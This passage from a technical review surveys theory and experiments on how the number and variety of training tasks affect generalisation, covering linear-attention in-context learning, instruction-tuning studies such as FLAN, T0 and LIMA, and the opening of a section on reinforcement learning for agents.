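A bound without constants cannot locate a diversity threshold. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, located one by calculating the error itself for a much simpler model. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines parts of its input according to how well they match. Linear attention keeps the products between pairs of inputs but drops the normalisation and the fully connected layers. With one such layer on the regression problem, the prediction for a new input x is, apart from a minor extra term,

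ŷ = x · Γ · (average of yᵢxᵢ over the prompt examples)

The average of yᵢxᵢ is a rough estimate of the hidden list w, and Γ is a d × d table of learned weights that corrects this estimate. Ridge regression gives the best Γ for any set of training sequences, so the trained model has an explicit formula.

Lu and colleagues let d, the length of the hidden list, grow without limit and set how fast the other quantities grow with it. The number of prompt examples grows in proportion to d, because there are d unknowns to estimate. The number of training sequences grows in proportion to d², because Γ has about d² weights. The number of tasks T grows in proportion to d, because the training tasks have to cover all d directions in which tasks can vary.

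They then measured the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. When both the prompts and the training data are long, the gap is

(1 − T/d) · (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if T is less than d, and 0 if T is greater than d

Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and c is the number of training sequences divided by d times the number of prompt examples. If d = 100, ρ = 0.25, c = 0.2 and the outputs have a variance of 1 before noise, the gap is 0.52 with 50 tasks, 0.26 with 75 and zero with more than 100. With prompts of ordinary length, the gap shrinks smoothly, roughly in proportion to d/T.

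The transition at T = d matches the condition of Tripuraneni and colleagues. Fewer than d lists cannot cover all d directions, so training misses some direction that a new task needs. The transition also fits Turnbull and Simon's small-model experiments, where four well-placed tasks were enough for three unknowns. In contrast, Lu and colleagues show that the formula for a pure memoriser closes the gap only when the number of tasks grows exponentially with d.

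Ordinary transformers fall between these cases. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of about 2,048 tasks per number in the list, for lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. The threshold therefore grew in proportion to d, as in the theory, but was about 2,000 times higher. This is probably because a transformer can store a set of lists and look up the best match, whereas one table of weights cannot. If so, the transition at T = d is better read as a minimum than as a forecast for larger models.

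More data does not always help in this model. As the number of training sequences approaches d², about one per weight, the error on new tasks rises sharply, then falls as more sequences are added. Lu and colleagues also found a peak at a number of sequences proportional to d² in transformers with ordinary attention. When there are fewer tasks than dimensions and enough training sequences, longer prompts eventually make predictions on new tasks worse. Both effects occur in training without a penalty on large weights, and adding the penalty flattens the peak.

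Some steps of the derivation are plausible but not rigorous, and Lu and colleagues support them with simulations that match the curves closely. The derivation assumes that training and target tasks come from the same distribution, which varies equally in every direction, and that every task has a known number of unknowns, d. Neither assumption holds for a deployed model. No one knows what d would be for the instructions people give an assistant.

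### Matching the target or adding variety

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, dropped the assumption that training and target tasks match. They kept the linear-attention model but let tasks vary more in some directions than in others, with different patterns of variation in the training and target tasks. The error on target tasks is the sum of two parts. The first depends on how unevenly the training tasks vary and on the overall size of the target tasks, but not on whether the two vary in the same directions. The second is the alignment measure, which multiplies the variation of the target tasks in each direction by a penalty for how poorly the model could learn that direction from training, then averages over directions. The penalty is high where the training tasks vary little. It also depends on the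 number of tasks, the length of the prompts and the noise, because these limit how much of the pattern a model can learn.

A simpler version divides the target variation in each direction by the training variation and averages the results. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in another:

- If the target tasks have the same variances, the measure is (1.5/1.5 + 0.5/0.5)/2 = 1.
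- If the target variances are swapped, it is (0.5/1.5 + 1.5/0.5)/2 = 1.67.
- If all the target variation, 2 in total, lies in the first direction, it is (2/1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.67.

Lower values are better, so this model would do best on target tasks concentrated where training was strongest, even though those tasks do not match the training distribution. Letey and colleagues prove the same result for their full measure when training sequences are plentiful.

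They also tested the measure on a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, keeping the training distribution fixed and varying the target. The measure's ranking of the target distributions closely matched their ranking by the transformer's error, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The simple ratio reached 0.96, so the corrections for limited data added little, while a general-purpose measure of matrix similarity reached only 0.39. The result extends the theory to another architecture but not to another kind of task, since these tasks were still regressions on lists of 20 numbers.

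Adding training tasks lowers the error on the target when the training distribution is well aligned with it. When the two are badly aligned, the error can fall and then rise, or rise throughout. This is probably because, with more tasks, the model estimates more precisely how little they vary in the directions the target needs, and so learns to discount those directions. If so, the developer would have to change which tasks are in the pool, since adding more of the same kind would make the problem worse.

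An exact match between the training and target distributions is not always best either. Letey and colleagues varied how quickly task variation falls from the strongest direction to the weakest, and compared training on the target distribution with training on a steeper one. With few tasks, the steeper distribution gave lower error because the model learned the most important directions well instead of learning all of them badly. A distribution that was too steep left out directions the target needed, and the advantage faded as the number of tasks grew. The theory therefore favours concentrating a small pool of tasks on the main directions of the target, and matching the target more closely as the pool grows.

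Developers of deployed assistants can rarely use this advice, because they do not know their target distribution and there is no agreed set of directions along which to measure instructions. The measure also captures only how much tasks vary in each direction. That information is enough for linear attention, but Turnbull and Simon's transformers behaved differently on pools with identical variation and different numbers of extreme tasks.

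### New tasks between the training groups

The same kind of model can also show what happens when training tasks come in separate groups. Kwon and colleagues compare two groups of regression tasks, each confined to its own set of directions, with a single group that varies equally in all q directions covered by the two sets. The two sets may overlap.

They follow the weights during training from a very small starting value. Directions that both groups use carry twice the signal of the others, so the model learns them first. One weight in the model scales its predictions in every direction. Learning the shared directions brings this weight close to its final value, and the model then learns the remaining directions quickly. In the single group, all q directions start from near zero and rise slowly together, which produces a long plateau in the loss. If s is the share of the q directions that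 both groups use, the main part of training time, relative to the single group, is

(1 + s)/(1 + √s)

This ratio is 1 when the groups share nothing or everything. It is lowest when s is about 0.17, at 0.83, a saving of 17%. With four shared directions out of twelve, as in one of the experiments, it is 0.85. A small GPT-2-style transformer trained on ordinary regression and on a version that used only half the inputs also learned the shared inputs first.

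The saving is modest, and it may come from emphasising some directions more than others rather than from the groups themselves. In the equations, training speed depends on the tasks only through the variance in each direction, so a model trained on a single group with the same uneven variance would learn just as fast. The derivation also assumes prompts of unlimited length and a particular relationship between how fast shared and unshared directions grow.

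Kwon and colleagues prove a stronger result for new tasks. Suppose one group of training tasks uses only the first of three inputs and the other group uses only the second. A task that weights both inputs equally then has zero probability in training, but the fully trained model still solves it, with an error that falls to the noise level as prompts get longer. The model has learned to rely on the estimate from the prompt in both directions, so it can handle any combination of the two. No training task used the third input, so the model does not use it either.

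The error on long prompts is q · sin²θ plus the noise for tasks tilted away from the training directions by an angle θ. With q = 10, the outputs have a variance of 10 before noise. The model fails to predict a quarter of this variance at 30 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees, and extra prompt examples do not help. Small GPT-2-style transformers showed the same pattern on prompts of up to 150 examples, for tasks both inside and outside the training directions. So did transformers that learned combinations of curves instead of weighted sums of inputs.

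However, covering every direction is not enough for real transformers. Goddard and colleagues trained models on tasks drawn from within 15 degrees of one direction. Such tasks still vary a little in every direction, so together they cover the whole space, but the models did poorly on tasks outside that range. The theorem assumes unlimited examples in each prompt, whereas their prompts had at most 50, and specialised models do better on short prompts. The theorem also assumes unlimited training and a single layer that cannot memorise. None of these assumptions holds for a deployed model, and it is unclear what would count as a combination of two language tasks. Translating a contract and then summarising it might, but the proof does not cover tasks done in sequence.

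### A bound for tasks of any form

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, do not restrict tasks to regression. A task is any probability distribution over input-output pairs, and the model makes a prediction from a collection of examples and a new input. It trains on T tasks with N examples of each, and receives k examples of a new task in the prompt, where k is at most N. Their bound on the extra error, compared with the best model of the same type, is of the order of

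T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/D) + k^(−1/D) + N^(−1)

D is how many numbers make up one input-output pair. The exponent s describes how complicated the task distribution is. Covering the tasks with a grid twice as fine takes about 2^s times as many grid points. The part with T is the error from seeing only a sample of tasks. The parts with N and k are the error from seeing only some examples of each task, in training and in the prompt.

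If the total number of training examples B = T × N is fixed, the best split makes the errors from T and N about equal, which gives

T ≈ B^(s/(s+D)) and N ≈ B^(D/(s+D))

With s = 6, D = 3, all constants set to 1 and a budget of a billion examples, the recommended split is a million tasks with 1,000 examples each. The two errors that depend on training are then 0.1 each, for a total of 0.20. The total rises to 0.33 with 1,000 tasks of a million examples each, and to 0.51 with 100 million tasks of 10 examples each. The recommended split has more tasks than examples per task because the task distribution is more complicated than any single task. Halving the 0.20 would take 512 times as much data. A prompt with eight examples adds another 0.5 to the error whatever the training budget, so in this example the length of the prompt matters more than any choice about training.

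The bound also applies when the training tasks come from a different distribution than the target tasks. Liu and colleagues measure the difference as the smallest average distance the training tasks would have to move to match the target tasks. The bound adds a penalty proportional to this distance. The multiplier depends on how sharply the loss and the model's predictions can change, and is about 4.8 if both change at most one for one. An average distance of 0.05 then adds 0.24, more than the other training errors combined. Increasing T or N does not reduce this penalty.

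A penalty in an upper bound may not appear in practice. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, the tasks between the two groups lie some distance from every training task, yet the model solves them without a penalty. Letey and colleagues found cases where deliberately mismatching the training and test tasks lowers the error. The distance treats all differences between tasks alike, but in the linear models the effect of a difference depends on whether it lies in a direction that training covered.

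The guarantee requires independent examples whose order does not matter, a training process that finds the best possible fit, and predictions that change smoothly as the examples change. Text violates at least the requirements on independence and order, and changing one word, such as "not", can reverse the right answer. D is a bigger problem for language. If an input-output pair had 1,000 numbers, a million prompt examples would reduce the k error term only from 1 to 0.986. Liu and colleagues show that a smaller number can replace D if the examples lie on a simpler surface within the full space, and that the error falls at a faster rate if the examples fall into clusters. The error from T does not improve in either case. Neither s nor the constants are known for language, so a developer cannot use the formula to work out how many tasks to collect.

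### Masked and next-token prediction under the same bound

Liu and colleagues prove error bounds of the same order for next-token and masked prediction. In their setup, next-token prediction predicts each output from the examples before it, while masked prediction hides one output and predicts it from all the other examples. The masked model therefore has more context for most of its predictions, and the next-token model predicts its early outputs from very few examples. Averaged over a long sequence, this disadvantage changes the error only by a constant factor, so both bounds shrink at the same rate as T, N and k grow. This does not show that the methods perform equally well, because the constants may differ and the true errors may be far below the bounds.

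They compared the two by training small transformers from scratch on four kinds of synthetic task: regression on lists of 20 numbers, the same regression with noise added at test time, decision trees, and random two-layer neural networks. The masked model performed about as well as a GPT-2-style next-token model on all four. On noiseless regression, both matched ordinary least squares once the prompt contained more than 20 examples. On decision trees, given enough examples, the masked model beat standard methods fitted separately to each prompt.

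The comparison did not give the two models equal resources. For regression, the masked model had 6 layers and 200,000 training steps, while the next-token model had 12 layers and 500,000 steps, but the masked model trained on eight copies of each sequence with a different output hidden in each. For decision trees, the masked model trained for longer than the next-token model. Hiding one number in a list of clean examples is also much simpler than hiding words in ordinary text, although other researchers have found that masked models can learn from examples in language. Every training prompt contained a newly drawn task, so the number of tasks never varied, and the target distribution matched the training distribution apart from the added noise. The tests therefore support the comparison between the two objectives, but they do not test the predicted effects of the number of tasks or of distance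 from the target.

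## Instruction-tuning experiments that add or remove training tasks

Researchers instruction-tune copies of one pretrained model on different numbers of tasks written in ordinary language, then compare the copies on tasks that none of them trained on. Most of the evidence that training on more instruction tasks is better comes from five projects that published such comparisons between 2021 and early 2023.

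### Five projects from 2021 to 2023

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, a Google team tuned a 137-billion-parameter language model on 62 datasets to produce FLAN. The team grouped the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). A dataset counted as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset in its cluster, so the team tuned a separate model to test each cluster. They also excluded closely related tasks from training, such as paraphrase detection for models tested on inference.

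The team held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, in which a model answers from memory, then added the seven other clusters to the training set one at a time, largest first. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. All models trained for 30,000 steps, so the gain did not come from longer training. Because the clusters were always added in the same order, the results do not show which helped most. Instruction tuning improved held-out performance in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer. The team suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

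T0, published a month later, did not show this size limit. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports gains on held-out tasks at both 3 billion and 11 billion weights. It suggests two reasons for the difference: T0's base model had learned by masked prediction, and T0's prompts were more varied. The researchers held out inference, sentence completion, word sense disambiguation and coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to). They then trained versions on 39, 49 and 55 datasets, and median accuracy on all five inference datasets rose at both steps. These three versions do not show whether the gains came from the number of datasets or from their similarity to the test. The largest version trained on everything except inference, including sentence completion, which the researchers had originally held out because it might be too similar to inference.

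Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, raised the number of tasks to 1,616, each with a written definition and worked examples from one of 88 contributors. They held out 12 categories containing 119 English tasks, which left 757 English tasks for training, and tuned models with 3 billion parameters on random subsets of the training tasks. On the held-out tasks, ROUGE-L, which measures how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer, rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks and had not flattened at 757.

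The model's score rose by about 2.3 points with each doubling of the number of training tasks, from 48.4 with 128 tasks to 54.3 with all 757. The first doubling took 128 extra tasks, and doubling again from 757 would take another 757. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping at 64. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model, since one with 770 million weights scored 48.0 with all 757 tasks, almost the same as the larger model with 128.

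In late 2022 Google combined several earlier collections into one of 1,836 tasks and used it to tune two families of models, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, which had up to 540 billion weights. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of Flan-T5, the largest with 11 billion weights, on random subsets ranging from 8 tasks to the whole collection. They tested each model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores again rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. Every size did best with the full collection except the smallest, which scored highest with fewer tasks.

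Scores on the training tasks, by contrast, peaked at around 200 tasks in total and then declined. Longpre and colleagues measured this on eight training tasks that they included in every subset. Larger models peaked later and lost less. A developer who already knows which tasks users will bring therefore has a reason to stop adding tasks much earlier than one who doesn't.

In the last of the five projects, Iyer and colleagues tuned a model with 30 billion weights on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, for 4,000 steps each. As the number of tasks grew, scores rose on tasks from held-out categories and on new tasks from training categories, but stayed level on the training tasks. They also added whole categories, from 4 to 93, again largest first. Zero-shot scores on new tasks improved, but few-shot scores were mixed and tended to fall. The first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so most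 of the gain from adding tasks may have occurred below this test's starting point.

| Model | Weights | Held-out test | Training tasks compared | Result on the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 137 billion | Three whole clusters | 1 to 7 clusters | Still rising at 7 |
| T0 | 11 billion | Inference | 39, 49 and 55 datasets | Rose at both steps |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 3 billion | 12 categories | Up to 757 tasks | Still rising at 757 |
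| Flan-T5 | Up to 11 billion | MMLU | 8 to 1,836 tasks | Flattened only in the smallest model |
| OPT-IML | 30 billion | New categories, and new tasks in familiar ones | 16 to 1,024 tasks | Rose in both |

### Collections with more tasks and lower scores

Each project drew its smaller and larger sets of tasks from a single collection. When different collections are compared, the one with more tasks does not always give better results. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on several collections and tested it zero-shot on MMLU. It scored 41.4 after tuning on FLAN's 62 datasets, but only 35.6 after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 25 times as many tasks. Tuning on the combined collection gave 50.3.

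They also left out one source at a time from an equally weighted mixture of six. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies about 1,550 of the 1,836 tasks, yet removing it lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing the part of T0's collection that FLAN had not used, a much smaller set, lowered it to 44.7. A likely reason is that Super-NaturalInstructions has a distinctive layout with long definitions, so its tasks may teach a model to handle that layout more than to answer examination questions. Similarly, Iyer and colleagues found that giving Super-NaturalInstructions a larger share of training improved scores on new tasks from its familiar categories but had little effect on its held-out categories.

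Adding a few tasks of a new kind can improve generalisation more than adding hundreds of a familiar kind. Iyer and colleagues compiled 14 reasoning datasets, whose answers spell out the steps before the conclusion. They held out two for validation and added others to a collection of about 1,500 training tasks. On the two held-out datasets, the ROUGE-L score rose from 12.2 to 31.6. Some of that rise must come from the model learning to write out the steps, because ROUGE-L rewards similar wording, but performance also improved on several unrelated held-out categories. A training mixture with 1% reasoning data worked best overall, and larger shares reduced the gains on some tests.

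Developers can also create new kinds of task from existing data. Input inversion reuses a question-answering dataset for the reverse task, where the model sees an answer and writes a question for it. When Longpre and colleagues removed the inverted tasks, the zero-shot MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while the zero-shot score on trained tasks did not change. The drop in MMLU was larger than when they removed any of the other three techniques they tested. Since the inverted tasks contain no new source text, this is some of the clearest evidence from real language that variety in the tasks themselves helps.

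### String rewriting with a fixed number of examples

It is hard to add tasks to real instruction data while keeping everything else the same, so Zhang and colleagues used an artificial problem in which rules are easy to generate and their wording never varies. The model is given a rule and a string of letters and must apply the rule to the first place where it fits. For example, the rule "an → ox" turns "banana" into "boxana". The rule stands in for an instruction, and the string for the text it applies to.

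In one experiment, small transformers were trained from scratch on one million examples in total, and the number of rules those examples covered was varied. All the test rules were new. With fewer than 300 rules, the models never generalised, although each rule had more than 3,000 examples. With 1,000 rules or more, they always did, even when each rule appeared only a few times. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules.

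The jump resembles the diversity threshold in the regression experiments, but those test few-shot learning, whereas here the prompt states the full rule and the model only needs to learn to follow it. A model that had learned only the training rules could not use a new one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of rules is what matters, and giving each rule many examples plainly did not help. But because the total number of examples was fixed, more rules also meant fewer repetitions of each, which may have made the training rules harder to memorise. This part of the design cannot separate the two effects. A later test partly separates them, using a pretrained model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The model had to replace a word and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters, and it again did better with more instructions. At 9,000 instructions, halving the number of examples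 for every instruction did not hurt performance, but cutting the total unevenly, so that some instructions lost more examples than others, did.

Uneven data had the same effect in the simpler problem. When a few rules accounted for most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules generalised much worse, because many rules became so rare that the models effectively trained on fewer than 500. Models trained on 10,000 rules had more than they needed and got only slightly worse. Real instruction collections are usually uneven, so a model effectively trains on fewer tasks than the collection lists.

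The variety of the rules mattered separately from their number. Zhang and colleagues restricted the rules to strings with a pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated blocks ("abcabc") or mirror images. Models trained on one pattern could apply new rules of that pattern but scored zero on less regular ones, and combining the first two patterns did not help. Models trained on all three patterns failed on less regular rules when given 500 training rules, but reached high accuracy with 5,000. No individual training rule was less regular than before, so the benefit came from training on several distinct patterns.

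More varied training strings also improved generalisation. When the part to be replaced occurred exactly once in every training string, a model trained on 1,000 rules scored 41% on test strings where that part occurred 1 to 20 times. Mixing five different numbers of occurrences in training raised this to 94%. With 500 rules, models trained on this mixture scored 62%, while those trained on single occurrences scored zero. With 200 rules, no mixture worked. More varied inputs can therefore partly replace additional rules, but only when the number of rules is near the threshold.

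### General instructions for a coding model

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, then tested the idea on code generation. They replaced some of 20,000 programming instructions with the same number of general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They tuned two pretrained coding models, each with about 7 billion weights, and measured the share of programming problems each model solved at the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

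| Programming instructions replaced | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeQwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best when a tenth of the data was unrelated to programming, and the advantage shrank as that share grew. The table omits a mixture with 4,000 examples replaced because its published scores are identical for the two models on all four benchmarks, which is probably a copying error.

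The gains are small, and there is only one score per mixture. For DeepSeek-Coder, most of the improvement came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, and its stricter version. The model trained on the best mixture solved ten more HumanEval problems than the one trained on programming data alone, but did very slightly worse on MBPP, the other basic benchmark. The pattern also held with 75,000 instructions, where replacing 1,000 of them with general data raised the average score from 66.4 to 68.1, and replacing 15,000 raised it only to 67.2. The best share of general data was much lower at this size, about 1% to 3%, so developers cannot assume that a tenth is best for larger datasets.

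### A thousand examples, or a single task

Several results seem to point the other way. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples. They chose 750 for quality and variety from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or edited the other 250. Human judges compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answers equal or better in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

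Zhou and colleagues explain this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to give. A small, consistent set of examples should then be enough for tuning. If the hypothesis is right, most of what looks like generalisation from instruction tasks is pretrained ability that tuning makes easier to elicit.

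LIMA's 1,000 training examples, however, include nearly as many tasks. The prompts cover recipes, programming problems, short stories and dozens of other subjects, and 50 of them each come from a different Super-NaturalInstructions task. This is close to the design that worked best in string rewriting, with many tasks and few examples of each. Zhou and colleagues also tested variety directly on a smaller model. Tuning on 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange gave clearly better answers than tuning on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts nearly all have the form "How to ...". The two sites differ in other ways, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, but the result is consistent with the task-count curves.

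The other argument for fewer tasks comes from Jang and colleagues. Their best single-task model beat T0-3B, which was trained on about 300 tasks, but they had picked that model by its score on the test datasets. They also ran it on 13 datasets from another benchmark, BIG-bench, which they had not used to choose it. It averaged 48.1% against 46.8% for T0-3B, but was ahead on only six of the 13, and on one of those by less than a tenth of a point. So on data that did not influence the choice, the model trained on one well-chosen task did about as well as the model trained on about 300.

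No single training task worked well for every kind of test. Training on dialogue summarisation gave the best results on eight datasets that require writing text, where the model beat T0-3B by an average of 6.8 points. The same model scored 9.2 points below T0-3B on the 11 datasets that require choosing an answer. Training on multiple-choice questions worked best for those, which is unsurprising because the format is similar.

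These experiments and the five projects answer different questions. The task-count curves show what happens when a developer draws tasks without knowing what users will ask for. Training on a single task is then a poor choice, since nearly all the single-task models did worse than T0-3B. Jang and colleagues show what a developer could gain by knowing the target. Choosing the best single-task model for each of the 11 datasets would give an average of 63.4%, against 51.4% for T0-3B and 60.8% for a version of T0 almost four times as large. The linear theory of Letey and colleagues also implies that knowing the target helps, since it favours concentrating a small pool of tasks where the target needs them.

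LIMA also differed from the five projects in its evaluation, which had judges compare long answers to open requests. Much of what the judges rewarded was probably tone, layout and completeness. The five projects mostly scored short answers to academic test questions, where the content is right or wrong. A thousand good examples may be enough to teach a model to write complete, well-presented answers but not to answer test questions correctly.

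A narrower disagreement remains over quantity. *Active Instruction Tuning* (Kung, Yin et al., 2023) tuned a model with 7 billion weights on random subsets of Alpaca's instructions, from 1,000 to 16,000, and compared each with a model tuned on all 52,000. Two OpenAI models acting as judges preferred the model tuned on the full set by a wide margin over those tuned on the smallest subsets, and the margin narrowed as the subsets grew. More tasks from Alpaca were therefore better than fewer, yet LIMA's 1,000 examples were better than all of Alpaca. These results can both hold if the two collections differ enough in the quality of their examples. LIMA's own tests support this explanation, because removing the quality filters from its Stack Exchange data lowered helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale.

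### Choosing which tasks to add

If the match between training tasks and the target task matters this much, a developer should choose training tasks deliberately. Jang and colleagues tested a simple way to automate the choice. They took 32 unlabelled inputs from a new task and found the most similar training examples by comparing numerical representations of the text. They then used the model trained only on the task that appeared most often among those examples. This method averaged 53.5% on the 11 datasets, two points above T0-3B and nearly ten below the best possible choice of single-task model. On the text-writing datasets it scored five points below T0-3B. Text similarity is evidently a weak guide to which training task will help.

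Such methods also need a known target. Kung and colleagues looked for tasks that would improve a model on unseen tasks in general. Their method measures how much a model's behaviour depends on the exact wording of an instruction. It gives the model an instruction and an input and records the probability of its answer. It then deletes words from the instruction at random, each with a probability of 20%, and records the new probability of the same answer. For n inputs and k damaged versions of the instruction, the uncertainty of a task is

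U = the average, over the n inputs and k versions, of |p(answer | full instruction) − p(answer | damaged instruction)|

Suppose a model asked to label a contract clause answers "liability" with a probability of 0.80, and three damaged versions of the instruction give 0.75, 0.40 and 0.60. The differences are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.20, so U, their average, is about 0.22 for this input. The probability would change less if the model had firmly connected the instruction with the task. The method needs no correct answers, so a developer can apply it before paying anyone to label data.

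Kung and colleagues started with 68 random tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and added 68 at a time from a pool of 620. Adding the most uncertain tasks gave better scores on held-out tasks than adding random ones, up to a total of 340 tasks. Beyond that, the pool had run out of highly uncertain tasks. Adding tasks where the model gave its answer a low probability whatever the wording brought no benefit. The model they trained had 770 million weights, and the same tasks may not be useful to a much larger one, since the uncertainty measure depends on what the model already knows.

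One baseline in this experiment selected training tasks whose answers were already predictable to the model. At first it did well on the text-writing tasks in the test set, but it did poorly on similar tasks in the validation sets. The researchers attributed the early success to chance resemblance between the selected tasks and the test tasks. With only one test set, the baseline would have looked like a general improvement.

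More recent work has shifted from collecting tasks to dividing a fixed number of training tokens among them. *ADAPT* (2025) compares three ways of doing this for the 20 largest task types in Super-NaturalInstructions. One baseline gives each type an equal share, and another sets shares in proportion to the amount of data for each type. The third method learns the shares during training, adjusting them to improve validation results on the types where the model is doing worst. It aims for good results on every type, because a high average could hide failure on some, but it does not address how many types to include. A review in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the quality and variety of instruction data as important and reports that researchers still disagree about the best amount.

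### What else changes when tasks are added

Most of the evidence suggests that adding tasks helps for reasons beyond the extra examples that larger task sets usually contain. Wang and colleagues found no benefit beyond 64 examples per task, FLAN and OPT-IML kept the number of training steps constant, and the string-rewriting experiments kept the total number of examples constant. More tasks still helped in each case.

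In most instruction collections, new datasets come with new prompts, so plotting performance against the number of datasets mixes the two effects. The T0 experiments isolated the effect of prompts by keeping the datasets and training steps fixed and changing only the number of prompts per dataset. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised median accuracy on eight of 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that reversed the original task, such as writing a question for a given answer, raised it on nine. The FLAN experiments showed almost no benefit from extra prompts, perhaps because the prompts were less varied than T0's.

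A model can apparently learn dozens of tasks and still be unable to use what it learned when a request is in an unfamiliar style. When Wang and colleagues tested T0 on their held-out tasks, it scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of its untuned base model, while their own model of the same size scored 62.0. Copying the answer from a worked example in the prompt scored 28.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0 did badly because their instructions look very different from the prompts it was trained on.

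Training in one prompt format also transfers poorly to the other. Wang and colleagues trained one model on written definitions and another on pairs of worked examples, then tested each on held-out tasks in both formats. The definition model scored 45.0 from definitions and 36.4 from examples, while the example model scored 22.4 and 49.3. A model trained on both formats together scored 42.1 and 49.0, close to the better model in each format. Longpre and colleagues found that training on one format can even improve performance in the other. Making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot scores.

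The most serious confound is overlap between training and test tasks. Suppose five of the 757 English training tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions closely resemble a particular test task. A random subset of 50 tasks will include at least one of the five 29% of the time, and a subset of 400 will include one 98% of the time. The average test score would then rise with the number of tasks even if the other 752 contributed nothing. Experiments with random subsets cannot distinguish this effect from a general ability to follow instructions, and all the longer curves come from such experiments.

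Researchers have used rules of varying strictness to limit overlap between training and test tasks. FLAN excluded whole task clusters and closely related clusters. Wang and colleagues excluded any training task that used the same source dataset as a test task. This removed about 190 of 1,462 candidates in the multilingual version of their experiment. Iyer and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words or word pieces and inspected every pair of tasks where these affected more than 1% of the test examples. They kept pairs that shared a broad source such as Wikipedia but had unrelated answers. These checks catch shared text but not tasks that are the same in substance with different text, such as sorting complaints by department in training and sorting contract clauses by type in the test.

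LIMA's test prompts have the same weakness. The two groups who wrote the training and test prompts had been in contact beforehand, and when Zhou and colleagues closely examined 50 test answers, 43 were to prompts with a related format in training. They therefore assembled 20 prompts with no related format in training. The model failed on four of these (20%), compared with six of the original 50 (12%), and 45% of its answers were rated excellent, compared with 50%. The drop is small, but with only 20 prompts a much larger one could have gone unnoticed.

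Removing a whole family of tasks and measuring the loss is a more direct test. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports such a test for AI agents, using a method that builds up reusable skills rather than instruction tuning. Leaving one of two families of simulated household tasks out of training led to at most three fewer successes on a test of 17 or 18 tasks from that family. Skills learned elsewhere largely carried over, although three in 17 is still a loss of 18 percentage points. Training on the most tasks also beat training on the fewest in all nine combinations of benchmark and model, though one model did best on the household tasks with 60 of the 90 available.

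Holding a task out of the tuning data cannot make it new to the pretrained model. T0's researchers checked that the held-out test data had not leaked into the pretraining text, but they also point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, which are in effect training examples for closed-book question answering. Pretraining text may also contain less obvious examples of natural language inference. If performance on held-out tasks rises with the number of tuning tasks, this shows that more tuning tasks make a model better at using its abilities on request, but not how many of those abilities the tuning created.

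## Reinforcement learning experiments on new environments

In instruction tuning, a new task changes the model's input and expected output, but the model still gives a single text answer. When a model acts as an agent, for example by searching a database or shopping on a website, a new environment can also change the available commands, the kinds of response they return and the criteria for success. Researchers often train such models with reinforcement learning, and several groups have measured how well the training transfers to environments the model was not trained in.

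### How a model trains in an environment

Suppose the law firm wants an agent that labels clauses in its contract database. The environment gives the model an instruction, such as "Label every liability clause in this lease", and a list of commands for searching, opening and labelling documents. The model writes a command, the environment runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. The rollout ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a step limit. A program then checks the database and returns a reward, for instance 1 if every label is correct and 0 otherwise.

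Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It collects a group of rollouts of the same task, often eight, and compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task.

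### More tasks or more environments

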